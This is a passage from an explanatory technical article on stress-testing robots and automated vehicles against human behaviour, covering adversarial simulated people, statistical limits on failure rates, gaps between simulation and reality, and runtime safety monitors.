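With no penalty, the leap has the highest score. At $\lambda = 100$ the pedestrian waits, and the test finds nothing. At $\lambda = 20$ the search returns the pedestrian who steps out without looking, which is the case an engineer most needs to see.

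### How RIGID builds the frontier

He and colleagues' method, RIGID, runs this search at many values of $\lambda$ instead of choosing one. It works as follows:

1. Collect examples of normal interaction. Their experiment used 40 recordings of about 15 seconds each, or ten minutes in total.
2. Choose a value of $\lambda$ and train an adversarial human policy, a neural network that controls the simulated person and tries to maximise the score above.
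3. Alongside it, train a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell the adversary's behaviour from the recordings. Its target output is −1 for recorded behaviour and +1 for the adversary's. The adversary's penalty is the square of this output, so it is smallest at zero, where the discriminator can't tell the two apart.
4. Plot the trained adversary as a point. Its naturalness is the share of its behaviour that the discriminator classifies as normal. Its harm is the robot's loss of reward, on a scale from 0 to 1.
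5. Repeat with other values of $\lambda$, adding more of them where naturalness changes most.
6. Join the outermost points to form the frontier, and calculate the area under it.

Step 5 matters because a small change in $\lambda$ can switch the adversary to a different kind of behaviour, so evenly spaced values would leave gaps in the curve. A single frontier took 54 training runs and 648 processor-core hours.

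Each point on the frontier is a behaviour for which the search found no alternative both more natural and more harmful. If a robot fails only against bizarre behaviour, the curve drops steeply and the area under it is small. A large area means that fairly natural behaviour can also cause serious failures. He and colleagues warn that an isolated dangerous behaviour can still exist when the area is small, so engineers need to look at the whole plot.

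### The itch-scratching experiment

In the test case, a simulated robot arm attached to a person's seat had to scratch an itch on the person's forearm or upper arm, and only the person knew which. The robot and the person both gained reward when the robot scratched the right place and lost reward when it touched the body elsewhere. A run counted as a success if the robot made meaningful contact for 25 time steps, or just under 4 seconds.

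The simulated person was also a neural network, which He and colleagues had trained together with a robot to do the task well. They then froze this network and trained a new controller to assist it. The controller succeeded in nearly 100% of runs with this simulated person, but RIGID still found many behaviours with naturalness between 0.4 and 0.8 that made it fail.

He and colleagues built a virtual-reality version of the task to test whether people could do more harm than RIGID's adversaries. Eight novices watched successful runs, then let the robot assist them while they moved in their own way. An expert, one of the paper's authors, deliberately tried to make the robot collide. All of their runs fell below the frontier, so RIGID had found more harmful behaviour at each level of naturalness.

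He and colleagues take this as evidence that the frontier is exhaustive, meaning it encloses every failure a person could produce. Nine people are too few to establish that, and the paper's appendix contains evidence against it. When He and colleagues replaced the discriminator with a statistical measure of the difference between two sets of movements, the search found some failures that the original version had missed.

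In the virtual-reality study of two controllers, the expert found the one with the larger area easier to break. Extending an arm was enough to send it into an unstable rotation. This fits the claim that the area predicts how well a robot will cope in use, but the evidence is one person's experience with two controllers, and that person knew the method.

He and colleagues also checked the naturalness scores with 15 novices. The novices saw a normal run and two behaviours with similar scores, one from RIGID and one from a virtual-reality user, and chose which of the two was closer to the normal run. They saw no large difference, which supports the scores. However, they compared still images of single moments, so the study tested postures more than movements.

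Finally, He and colleagues retrained the controller on its failures. They picked out the most harmful adversaries with naturalness between 0.2 and 0.8 and resumed training, with these adversaries making up 15% of the simulated people. They compared the result with two existing ways of making a controller more robust:

| Training method | Area under the frontier | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.630 | 100% |
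| Training with three simulated people | 0.584 | 83% |
| PALM, which trains on a wide range of simulated behaviour | 0.668 | 95% |
| Standard training, then retraining on RIGID's failures | 0.473 | 100% |

Retraining on RIGID's failures gave the smallest area without reducing task success. By He and colleagues' own figures, PALM's area was larger than standard training's, although they write that the existing methods also improved robustness. The fall from 0.630 to 0.473 was measured in simulation, with the same kind of search that supplied the retraining examples, so real users might not see as large a benefit.

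#### What "natural" meant

The discriminator in this experiment learned what counts as "natural" from 40 recordings of a simulated person and none of real people, so a high score shows only that a behaviour resembles what the simulated person did. The discriminator might give a low score to someone with a tremor, although such a person could be a typical user of an assistive robot.

He and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest using recordings of real interactions, which RIGID could use without other changes. They argue that many assistive tasks have a standard form, such as extending an arm to put on a sleeve, which provides a clear norm for comparison. A norm is harder to find at the kerb, where some pedestrians wait, some edge forward and some cross early.

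The discriminator also has no memory, so it scores each moment separately. It can penalise an odd posture but not an odd sequence of ordinary postures. A pedestrian who stepped on and off the kerb five times in a few seconds might look normal at every moment.

### Virtual workers in factory cells

In a factory, engineers can restrict the simulated person more simply, by choosing which actions are available. In *Simulation-based Testing for Early Safety-Validation of Robot Systems*, Huck, Ledermann and Kröger (2020) introduced a virtual worker that a search algorithm steers into danger. They adapted the tree-search version of adaptive stress testing but dropped the reward for likely actions, because they wanted to find hazards however unlikely they were. Their test cell had to prevent all contact with a moving robot, so even an unlikely route to it counted as a flaw.

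*Virtual Adversarial Humans finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces* (Huck, Ledermann and Kröger, 2021) describes a later version in which the virtual worker has six walking motions and six upper-body motions, which combine into 36 actions. The worker walks at 1.6 m/s, the approach speed that an international standard assumes for people near protective sensors. Modelling every arm movement would have made the search too large, so the program checks at each step whether the worker could reach the robot, including around a fence.

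Each run consisted of eight actions lasting 0.2 s each. With 36 choices for each action, there were 36⁸, or about 2.8 trillion, possible sequences, and a search could try at most 320 of them. A run counted as unsafe if the worker touched the robot while it was moving fast enough to exceed the force limit for the body part involved. As in adaptive stress testing, the penalty for a safe run was smaller if it ended closer to harm.

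People who had not worked on the method built six simulated workplaces, each with a deliberate flaw. Huck and colleagues searched each workplace ten times with the guided method and ten times with random actions.

| Deliberate flaw | Guided: average tries | Guided: missed | Random: average tries | Random: missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening in the barrier too close to the robot | 16.3 | 0 | 37.4 | 0 |
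| Sensor mat does not cover the sides | 131.6 | 1 | 203.4 | 4 |
| Speed limit too high for head collisions | 83.1 | 0 | 115.8 | 1 |
| Robot within reach before it can stop | 14.9 | 0 | 28.5 | 0 |
| Scanner stops only one of two robots | 69.4 | 0 | 174.3 | 2 |
| Speed limit ignores the weight of the workpiece | 24.6 | 0 | 71.1 | 0 |

In total, the guided search missed the hazard in one of 60 runs and the random search in seven. The guided search's miss occurred in the cell with the sensor mat, where the worker could reach around either side of the fence. On one side, the worker could touch only a slow part of the robot, so the force stayed below the limit. The search settled on that fairly dangerous contact and never found the worse one on the other side.

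All six workplaces had a known flaw, so the experiment could not show how often the method would flag harmless situations in a workplace without flaws. Some false findings are likely, because the force estimate also counts contacts in which the robot is moving away from the worker. Huck and colleagues leave the final decision to a person, who replays each finding and judges whether it is realistic.

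#### When the worker learns the wrong lesson

*Hazard Analysis of Collaborative Human-Robot Systems* (Huck, 2024) describes a similar test of a mobile robot on a factory floor. The robot's controller forecast how workers would move and planned around them, with laser scanners as a backup. The simulated worker learned to wait until the robot was passing and then step into a gap between the front and rear scanner zones, where the robot could not avoid a collision.

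One version of the worker was rewarded at every step for being in danger, and a collision ended the run. Ten near misses worth 0.8 each, for example, would earn 8, while a collision worth 2 on the first step would end the run with only 2. The worker therefore provoked one near miss after another without exposing any hazard. When Huck rewarded only the most dangerous moment of each run, this behaviour almost disappeared.

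A free choice of actions can also produce sequences that nobody could carry out, such as putting down a part before picking it up. Huck therefore added rules about the order in which the worker can act. These rules make the simulated behaviour more realistic without any recordings of people. But they should also allow deviations from the correct procedure, since Huck argues that a hazard analysis has to include human error.

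### Measuring which situations the tests covered

Situation coverage measures how many kinds of encounter a test has tried, which a list of collisions doesn't show. Testers list the components of a situation, such as "the arm is moving" and "a person is in the cell", and count how many combinations occurred during testing. Each of these two components can be true or false, so there are four combinations. If the arm always moved when the cell was empty and always stood still when a person was present, the tests covered two of the four and missed the most dangerous one, in which the arm moves while a person is in the cell.

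In *SASSI*, Lesage and Alexander (2021) applied this idea to a simulated arm that moves between a workbench and a welder. A sensor stopped the arm when an operator entered the cell. A safety analysis had identified three hazards, such as a collision, and two unsafe control actions, such as moving the arm while something obstructs the cell. The software scored each of these from 0 to 1 by how close it came to happening.

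Lesage and Alexander compared random generation with five guided searches that used these scores, running 1,000 simulations with each method. Guidance made almost no difference. Random generation covered 54.82% of the possible states of pairs of components, and the guided searches covered 54.10% to 54.96%. All six methods triggered every hazard and every unsafe action. None could have reached 100% coverage, because some combinations are impossible, such as an operator standing at the bench and the welder at the same time.

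Huck and colleagues found a clear benefit from guidance, but their hazards were harder to find than Lesage and Alexander's. Lesage and Alexander's operator stood still throughout each run, and their setup was so dangerous that only one of the six methods found even a single safe configuration. In Huck and colleagues' tests, the virtual worker often had to combine several movements at the right time to trigger a hazard. Even so, random search found the hazard every time in three of their six workplaces. Guidance seems to be worth the effort mainly when failures are rare or require a particular sequence of actions.

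The study revealed more about the safety analysis than about the search. Lesage and Alexander had expected an unsafe control action to accompany every hazard, which would have made such actions useful warning signs. Across 6,000 configurations, they found many hazards with no unsafe control action. In some of these, the operator collided with a stationary arm. The safety analysis had missed this because it did not treat the operator's movement as a control action. The tests also showed that the arm could reach outside the cell and hit someone there.

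### Keeping many different failures

Some of the searches in *SASSI* used quality diversity, an optimisation method that collects many different solutions instead of a single best one. *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2020) applied it to shared autonomy, in which a person guides a robot arm while the robot works out which object they want and helps them reach it.

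The method uses the MAP-Elites algorithm, which stores scenarios in a grid. One axis might be the amount of noise in the person's commands and the other the distance between two objects. The algorithm makes a slightly changed copy of a stored scenario, simulates it and finds the matching cell. It keeps the new scenario if the cell is empty or if the new scenario produces a worse failure than the one stored there. The finished grid can show how far apart the objects must be before the robot can tell which one the person wants.

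For the car at the kerb, the axes could be the pedestrian's walking speed and the car's distance when they step out. The grid would show which combinations lead to a collision. A similar grid might have prevented the virtual worker's one miss, because if an axis separated the two sides of the cell, the search would have continued on both. But testers have to choose the axes in advance, and failures that differ in other ways compete for the same place in the grid.

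Filling a grid takes many simulations. In *Surrogate Assisted Generation of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, Bhatt, Nemlekar and colleagues (2023) reduced the number needed by training models to predict how the person and robot would behave, then using the predictions to guide the search. They tested the method on shared autonomy and on a task in which a person and a robot work in the same space. They also reproduced failures in real interactions, so these were not just quirks of the simulator, but this does not show how often ordinary users would cause them.

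A test also needs to vary the surroundings. *Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization* (Nikolaidis, 2024) gives the example of a robot that helps people steam vegetables and performs well with every participant in a user study. But in a home where the stove is farther from the sink, the arm reaches its torque limits and drops a pot of boiling water. Adding participants to the study would not have revealed this problem if the laboratory layout never required such a long reach.

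### Keeping simulated traffic realistic

For road traffic, large collections of recorded driving provide a better reference for normal behaviour. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation as Evolution*, use a diffusion model that has learned to generate normal traffic. As the model turns random noise into vehicle movements, their method, E², pushes selected vehicles towards a collision with the tested car. In simplified form, E² minimises this cost:

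$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[ \Phi + \lambda \int_0^T \frac{1}{2}\left\| \frac{u_t}{g(t)} \right\|^2 dt \right]$$

The term $\Phi$ is lower for more dangerous scenes. The push at stage $t$ is $u_t$, and $g(t)$ is the strength of the model's random noise at that stage. The larger the push is relative to the noise, the more it adds to the integral. The expected value of the integral equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions) between the altered traffic and normal traffic. The weight $\lambda$ therefore has the same role as in RIGID.

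E² first simulates the scene without interference and looks for vehicles that come close to colliding. It rules out those that could not plausibly cause trouble, such as parked cars that block nobody, and interferes with only some of the rest. It approximates its objective function with two terms, one that steers vehicles towards a collision and one that keeps them within physical limits and traffic rules.

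Guo and colleagues tested the two pushes separately and together. With only the push that enforces the rules, 3.57% of runs ended in a collision. The rate was 51.43% with both pushes and 87.86% with only the push towards a collision. In that last version, vehicles also left the road in 1.44% of runs instead of 0.10%. The version with the most collisions was also the least realistic, so the collision rate alone is not enough to choose a version.

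They also compared the full method with existing ones on nuScenes, a dataset of recorded driving. These are the results for E² and three of the others:

| Method | Realism score (higher is better) | Runs with a collision | Runs with a vehicle off the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTG | 0.80 | 1.18% | 0.20% |
| CCDiff | 0.70 | 39.90% | 4.11% |
| STRIVE | 0.61 | 51.28% | 3.31% |
| E² | 0.74 | 60.29% | 0.14% |

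E² found the most collisions and kept nearly all vehicles on the road, although CTG's traffic scored better on realism. That score compares statistics on vehicle movement with those from recorded driving. A car that cuts in at an ordinary speed could therefore score well even if no driver would have cut in at that moment. The collision rate also doesn't show whether the tested car could have avoided the crash.

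The collision rate can also be misleading when engineers compare controllers, because it doesn't account for impact speed. Two simple driving models each crashed in 51.43% of runs, with an average relative impact speed of about 2 m/s. A partly learned controller crashed in 25.71% of runs, but at an average of 19.70 m/s. Guo and colleagues then retrained one of the simple controllers on the generated scenes, and its failure rate in new scenes fell by 30% to 37.5%.

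These experiments covered only interactions between vehicles. To use E² at the kerb, engineers would need an equally good model of how pedestrians normally move and how they respond to an approaching car.

### Tests with real people

*HARP-Bench* (2026) tests robot arms on 37 tasks in which a simulated person gives cues, helps, interrupts or works nearby. Controllers that completed more tasks were not consistently safer, so task success is a poor substitute for a safety test here too. Training with people present improved results in simulation. It also helped on a real robot when the person contributed to the work, but not when the person interrupted. The simulated people follow scripts and do not continuously adapt to the robot. The paper also warns that safety in simulation is not evidence of safe deployment.

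*Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) tested a four-legged robot against a real person in a game where the attacker had to reach a line within a time limit while the defender tried to stop them. Trackers recorded both players' positions. The person used strategies that had not appeared in the robot's training.

With CPO, one of the comparison methods, the robot broke the safety rules in every trial in which it attacked. It had no violations in defence, but only because it moved passively across the field and did not challenge the person. Counting violations alone would have made the defence result look like a success. The paper also reports each human opponent's peak speed and acceleration, to show how demanding their movements were for the robot.

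A real opponent can do only what a human body allows, so this test needs no discriminator to rule out impossible movements. But the person was trying to win, so the game is a poor guide to how people normally behave around robots. The same kind of test would also be too dangerous to run with a car and a pedestrian.

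## How much does a passed stress test prove?

Warner and colleagues ran the commercial truck planner through 2,000 random cut-ins without a collision. Because the cut-ins were random, an engineer can use the result to calculate an upper limit on how often the planner fails in this simulated scenario. The engineer could not calculate that limit from 2,000 attempts by an adversarial search, even if it also found no collisions. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) reviewed 235 studies in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* and concluded that finding failures and estimating how often they occur require different kinds of evidence.

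### The rule of three

Suppose a controller fails with probability $p$ in each run. The chance of one clean run is $1-p$, and if the runs are independent, the chance of $n$ clean runs in a row is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

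The last step works because $\ln(1-p)$ is almost exactly $-p$ when $p$ is small. Statisticians call the resulting bound, $3/n$, the rule of three. A controller that failed more often than this would have less than a 5% chance of passing all $n$ tests, so engineers can claim with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is lower.

For the truck, the upper limit is 3/2,000, or 0.15%, about one collision in 667 cut-ins. The planner may be far safer than that, but 2,000 runs are too few to show it. To support a target of one failure in a million, the team would need about 3 million clean runs. At about 47 seconds each, the time Warner and colleagues' runs took, these would take roughly 4.5 years on one machine. A thousand machines could finish in under two days and would cost about $47,000 at the $1.20 per machine-hour used in the study's cost estimates. If one of the 3 million runs failed,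 the upper limit would rise to about 4.7/$n$, or 1.6 in a million, and the team would miss its target.

*STADS* (2018), a paper on the statistics of software testing, quotes an earlier view that testers could not complete between 1 million and 100 million failure-free executions in a reasonable time. Cheap parallel computing has made the lower end of that range practical in simulation, but not on the road. ISO 21448, a safety standard for driving functions that can be hazardous even when no component is faulty, includes a formula for the distance a car must drive without a hazardous event. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) gives it as

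$$\tau = -\frac{\ln \alpha}{A_H}$$

where $A_H$ is the acceptable number of hazardous events per kilometre and $\alpha$ is the accepted chance of passing a car that doesn't meet it. With $\alpha = 0.05$, this is the rule of three again. If the acceptable rate is one event per 100 million km, the car has to cover 300 million km without one. At an average of 50 km/h, day and night, that would take a single car about 680 years and a fleet of 100 almost seven. The routes must also include the relevant hazards, so 300 million km on quiet motorways would not be enough.

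The runs have to be independent too. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, warn that successive decisions by the same software are often linked, so independence is at best an approximation. If a monitor checks the pedestrian at the kerb ten times a second for 20 seconds, its log contains 200 clean checks of a single encounter.

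### Recovering a rate from provoked failures

Most random runs are spent on encounters in which nothing goes wrong. Importance sampling avoids this by drawing disturbances from a different distribution $q(x)$, called the proposal, which produces failures more often than the ordinary distribution $p(x)$. It then corrects for this by giving each failure a weight:

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\text{failure}_i]\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

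Here $\hat{\mu}$ is the estimated failure rate and $N$ is the number of runs. If the proposal makes a disturbance 500 times as common as usual, each resulting failure counts as 1/500 of a failure. *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) uses the method to test a system that keeps aircraft from hitting the ground.

In the earlier kerb example, the pedestrian stepped out at 12 m in 0.08% of encounters and at 6 m in 0.02%. Both cases end in a collision, so the true rate is 0.1%. Suppose the proposal raises each to 40% and the team simulates 1,000 encounters:

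| Pedestrian steps out at | Ordinary probability | Proposal probability | Weight | Expected collisions | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 m | 0.08% | 40% | 0.002 | 400 | 0.8 |
| 6 m | 0.02% | 40% | 0.0005 | 400 | 0.2 |

Although 80% of the simulated encounters ended in a collision, the weighted total is 1.0, and dividing it by 1,000 runs gives the correct rate of 0.1%. With 1,000 ordinary random runs, the team would expect one collision and have a 37% chance of seeing none.

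A poor proposal can distort the estimate. Suppose the team thinks only very late steps are dangerous, so its proposal has the pedestrian step out at 6 m in 80% of runs and at 12 m in just 0.1%. Each 12 m collision now has a weight of 0.8, and the estimate depends on how many of them happen to occur in 1,000 runs:

| Collisions at 12 m | Chance | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0.02% |
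| 1 | 37% | 0.10% |
| 2 | 18% | 0.18% |
| 3 or more | 8% | 0.26% or more |

The estimate is still correct on average, but a team that runs the test once has a 37% chance of reporting a fifth of the true rate. The team would have no warning, because it would see about 800 collisions, all with the same small weight. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which applies importance sampling to language models, calls this problem under-coverage. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) includes an example in a test problem with three separate failure regions, where one of the methods compared missed the third region and gave a biased estimate.

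The ideal proposal is the failure distribution that DiFS tries to learn. Every failure would then have the same weight, equal to the failure rate, but calculating that weight requires knowing the rate in advance. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) uses a more practical safeguard, drawing some of the runs from the ordinary distribution. If half the runs come from there, no weight can exceed 2. The team may still not find the missing failures, because 500 ordinary runs would include a step at 12 m only 0.4 times on average.

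### Why an empty search sets no limit

The rule of three applies to runs drawn at random from the disturbance distribution. A falsification tool chooses each run based on earlier ones, so it can use all its runs on one kind of situation. It might run 2,000 tests that vary when a pedestrian steps off the kerb from the left, without ever trying one who emerges between parked vans on the right. Dividing 3 by 2,000 would then not give a valid upper bound on the probability of failure.

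*Part-X* (2021) describes falsification tools as best-effort methods that guarantee nothing about remaining failures when the test budget runs out, and calls this a major obstacle to using them for certification. The paper proposes an algorithm that also estimates the probability that failures exist and identifies where they may lie, and demonstrates it on a benchmark based on the F-16 fighter jet. Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, reports that software engineers who use automated testing also face the question of how much a campaign that exposes no bugs proves.

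Some of Huck and colleagues' factory searches found nothing unsafe even though the workplace had a known flaw. If all 320 action sequences in a random search end safely, the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence limit of about 0.9% on how often random sequences cause harm. Real workers don't choose their movements at random, so the limit doesn't directly apply to them.

### What the estimate assumes

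Even a correctly calculated rate applies only to the disturbances and situations tested. If pedestrians at one kerb step out at 12 m in 0.4% of encounters instead of 0.08%, the collision rate there is 0.42%, about four times the estimate. The truck's 0.15% limit likewise depends on the assumed sensor noise.

The limit is also per cut-in, not per kilometre. If a truck meets one such cut-in every 100 km, a collision rate of 0.15% would mean one collision every 67,000 km, which would be unacceptable. To turn a test result into a risk on the road, engineers need to know how often each situation occurs, and they can't get that from a set of scenarios chosen because they are dangerous.

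The result also depends on what counts as a failure. Counting near misses as well as collisions would raise the failure rate in the truck's DiFS runs from 3% to 6.3%. Near misses were runs with a time to collision below 1.5 s, but another study of cut-ins, discussed below, used a limit of 0.5 s. That study's separate lane-change test also counted a car as failing if it ended more than 2 m from its goal, which isn't necessarily dangerous.

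### Two simulators, different verdicts

*SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the choice of simulator matters by running 592 driving scenarios in both a simple simulator and a detailed one. One of the two controllers tested, Autoware Mini, had to brake for a pedestrian crossing a straight road, much like the car at the kerb. In the simple simulator, it received the exact positions of obstacles, and its motion followed a basic formula. In the detailed one, it had to detect obstacles from simulated laser measurements, and the physics was more realistic.

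The simulators agreed on 78.5% of scenarios for Autoware Mini and 62.3% for the other controller, FrenetiX. In most of the scenarios where they agreed, nothing went wrong. Both simulators reported a failure in only 1.7% of all scenarios. Some scenarios came from a search for failures, so these percentages do not apply to ordinary traffic.

The difference was largest in a cut-in test. In 2.5 hours, a search using the simple simulator tried about 612 scenarios on average and found no failures that the detailed simulator confirmed. A search using the detailed simulator tried 320 and found about 129 failures. A search can run more scenarios and still miss failures if its simulator leaves out their causes.

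Sorokin and colleagues' method trains a classifier to predict when the two simulators will agree, and uses the simple one only in those cases. It found an average of 2.1 times as many confirmed failures as the detailed simulator alone, with 31% fewer detailed simulations. But when they reran a sample of scenarios that had passed in the simple simulator, 20% of the pedestrian scenarios and 16% of the FrenetiX scenarios failed in the detailed one. Any failure rate calculated from such passes would be far too low, and more runs in the simple simulator would not correct it.

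Even the detailed simulator is only a model. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, compared simulation with a small physical car that had to stay in its lane and avoid obstacles. They tested a modular controller, with separate perception and planning, and an end-to-end one, which maps camera images directly to driving commands. These are the results from the harder of two courses in their main test room:

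| Controller | Failures in simulation | Failures with virtual objects added to real sensor data | Failures in reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| End-to-end | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

The simulation made the modular controller look safer than it was. Eight runs are too few for the rule of three to be accurate, but the exact calculation for eight clean runs puts the upper limit on the failure rate at 31%, while the physical car failed half the time. Another 8,000 clean simulated runs would have lowered the limit to about 0.04% without changing the physical car's failure rate.

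Eight runs are too few to measure either rate precisely, but a follow-up test identified why the modular controller failed on the physical car. When the researchers gave it the true obstacle positions, the car completed all eight runs. The failures had come from perception errors that the simulation did not reproduce. The end-to-end controller did better on the physical car than in simulation on this course, but in a different room it failed all three physical runs and passed all three simulated ones. Engineers therefore could not correct the simulator's results by assuming it was always too strict or always too lenient.

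### People who do something the model doesn't allow

A model of a person can leave out some kinds of behaviour entirely. In *A Deployment Framework for Formally Verified Human-Robot Interactions*, Lestingi, Askarpour and colleagues (2021) studied a robot that leads one person through a hospital corridor and then follows a doctor to collect tools. They built a formal model of the robot and both people and used 389 simulated runs to estimate the probability that the robot would complete its task. The estimate was between 0.90 and 1 in each configuration they tested.

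A real user then controlled the people in a more realistic simulation. Ordinary runs matched the estimates well. But in one run, the second person wandered instead of taking the shortest route and became exhausted after walking for about 450 seconds, so the task failed. The formal model allowed people to disobey a command or choose when to start and stop, but not to leave the planned path.

In another run, the doctor set off about 270 seconds late and the robot's battery went flat. The team could deal with that by starting with a fuller battery, but they would have to change the human model to account for wandering.

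Importance sampling can't correct for this kind of gap. If the human model gives wandering a probability of zero, any test that includes wandering has a weight $p(x)/q(x)$ of zero, however often the tester provokes it. The estimate would stay the same even if every person who wandered caused a failure. Making simulated people more natural helps only if the model includes what real people do.

### When the software changes

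A clean test record applies only to the version of the controller that produced it. Suppose a team finds a failure after 2 million runs, fixes it and completes another million without a failure. Only the last million runs tested the current version, so the rule of three gives an upper limit of three in a million on its failure rate. Lowering that limit to one in a million would require another 2 million clean runs, and the count would start again with the next update.

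Repeating every test after each update may be unnecessarily strict, since a change to the parking software might not affect how the car brakes for pedestrians. Salako and Muhammad cite statistical methods that carry evidence from an old version over to a new one on the assumption that the update is an improvement. But retraining a neural network can make it worse in situations it used to handle, so engineers need evidence for that assumption. In their review of the reality gap, Lambertenghi and colleagues call for methods that identify which earlier results an update affects, so that teams can repeat only the affected tests. They note that changing the simulator raises the same problem, even if the controller stays the same.

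### What a single failure is worth

An engineer can learn from a failure without knowing how often it occurs. Koren and colleagues' simulated car hit a pedestrian because it ignored people who had not yet left the kerb, and that one collision was enough to identify the rule that needed changing. A failure can also disprove a safety claim. Warner and colleagues classified five of the DiFS collisions as planner failures. If a specification requires the truck to avoid every collision that braking could prevent, each of those five is a counterexample, provided the sensor errors stayed within the specification.

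The failure has to be reproducible, preferably in more than one simulator. The small end-to-end car failed all five simulated runs on a course that it completed every time in reality, so an engineer who relied on the simulation alone might have spent weeks fixing a problem the real car didn't have. Sorokin and colleagues reduced this risk by checking every failure from the simple simulator in the detailed one. For a failure that matters, a test with a physical vehicle and a dummy pedestrian would be stronger evidence.

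Once engineers have confirmed and fixed a failure, they can rerun the same encounter on every new version of the software. At 47 seconds a run, this takes almost no time compared with 3 million random runs. Frequency matters again when a team has more failures than it can fix before release. A collision that occurs once in a thousand encounters should usually be fixed before one that occurs once in a billion, but a search that only collects failures doesn't measure how often each one occurs.

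## How does a runtime monitor keep a robot within rules and physical limits?

Even a well-tested controller can meet a situation that its tests never covered. Engineers can add a runtime monitor that checks each command before the robot carries it out, and a simple fallback for commands that fail the check. The controller can then be as complex as the task requires, because safety no longer depends on verifying it. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) credits the Simplex architecture of 1998 with formalising this arrangement. In Simplex, a verified baseline controller takes over when a more capable one threatens to break a safety condition.

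The monitor has to check whether the fallback would still work after the robot has carried out the command. Suppose the car's monitor assumes that the pedestrian at the kerb may step out at any moment. It runs every 0.1 s, during which the car travels 1 m, and the car needs 13 m to stop. With the pedestrian 20 m ahead, the planner can hold the car's speed for another cycle, because 19 m would remain. At 13.5 m the car can still stop, but one cycle later only 12.5 m would remain, so the monitor has to brake now.

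A car that applied this check to everyone standing near a road would brake constantly. The monitor also needs a rule defining what must not happen and an assumption about what people may do.

### Turning a written rule into a number

Engineers can write such rules in signal temporal logic, the formal language that falsification tools use. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, explain that each basic statement compares a quantity calculated from the robot's state with a threshold. Operators such as "always" and "eventually" then apply the statement to a chosen time interval. For example, "the gap to the pedestrian stays at least 2 m for the next 3 s" becomes

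$$\Box_{[0,3]}\,(d \ge 2), \qquad \rho = \min_{0 \le t \le 3}\,\bigl(d(t) - 2\bigr)$$

The box means "always", $d$ is the gap in metres and $\rho$ is the robustness, a margin that is negative when the car breaks the rule. For "eventually", the robustness is the largest margin in the interval instead of the smallest. If the car has to slow to 3 m/s at some point within 2 s, and its speed falls from 10 to 6 to 2 m/s, the margins are −7, −3 and +1, so the robustness is +1.

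A stress test calculates $\rho$ from a finished run, but a monitor has to evaluate a run still in progress. If it uses only past measurements, it detects a violation only after the car has broken the rule. A predictive monitor fills in the rest of the interval with forecasts. If the gap is 9 m now and the forecast gaps for the next three seconds are 5, 1.5 and 3 m, the robustness is −0.5. The monitor can then raise an alarm two seconds before the gap becomes too small.

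Forecasts can be wrong, so the monitor can also subtract an error bound from the robustness $\rho$. A forecast minimum gap of 2.6 m satisfies the rule by 0.6 m, but if forecasts can be off by 1 m, the worst-case robustness is −0.4 m. The size of $\rho$ is harder to interpret than its sign because, when a rule combines a distance with a speed, the size can depend on whether the engineer measures speed in metres per second or kilometres per hour.

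A monitor can also estimate the probability that the robot will break the rule. In *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026) define risk as the chance that the system will violate its specification within a set number of steps. Their example is an aircraft approaching a runway with vehicles on it. The monitor receives only noisy measurements of the vehicles, so it must infer their positions before estimating the risk.

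Skurka and colleagues use simulation runs to learn a model in which each probability is a range instead of a single number. The monitor reports the highest risk consistent with those ranges. If the probability that a pedestrian steps out within the next second is between 2% and 6%, the monitor uses 6%, and the car would brake if the alarm threshold were 5%. Using the highest risk produces more false alarms, and it works only if the true probability lies within the range.

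### Speed and separation monitoring

Factories have long used a simpler rule, which is that a robot must stop before anyone can reach it. Pereira, Baumann and colleagues, in *Improving Efficiency of Human-Robot Coexistence while Guaranteeing Safety*, list four modes that the industrial robot standard ISO 10218-1 allows in shared workspaces:

- The robot stops when a person enters its workspace.
- A person guides the robot by hand.
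- The robot adjusts its speed and its distance to people, which is speed and separation monitoring.
- The robot may touch people but limits its power and force.

Speed and separation monitoring must keep a person and a robot far enough apart to allow for how far both can move before the robot stops. Suppose a person walks towards a robot arm at 1.6 m/s while the arm moves towards them at 1 m/s. The arm takes 0.1 s to react and then another 0.4 s to stop. In those 0.5 s the person covers 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8 m. The arm moves 0.1 m before it reacts and, with steady braking, another 0.2 m before it stops. The monitor therefore has to trigger the stop when the two are at least 1.1 m apart.

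Most of this distance comes from the person's movement, but the robot can reduce it by slowing down, because a slower arm stops sooner. With the same reaction time and deceleration, the distances are:

| Robot speed | Time until stopped | Person's movement | Robot's movement | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 0.5 s | 0.80 m | 0.30 m | 1.10 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.3 s | 0.48 m | 0.10 m | 0.58 m |
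| 0.25 m/s | 0.2 s | 0.32 m | 0.04 m | 0.36 m |

Engineers add a margin for errors in the measured positions, and another for how far a hand can reach past a sensor before the sensor detects it.

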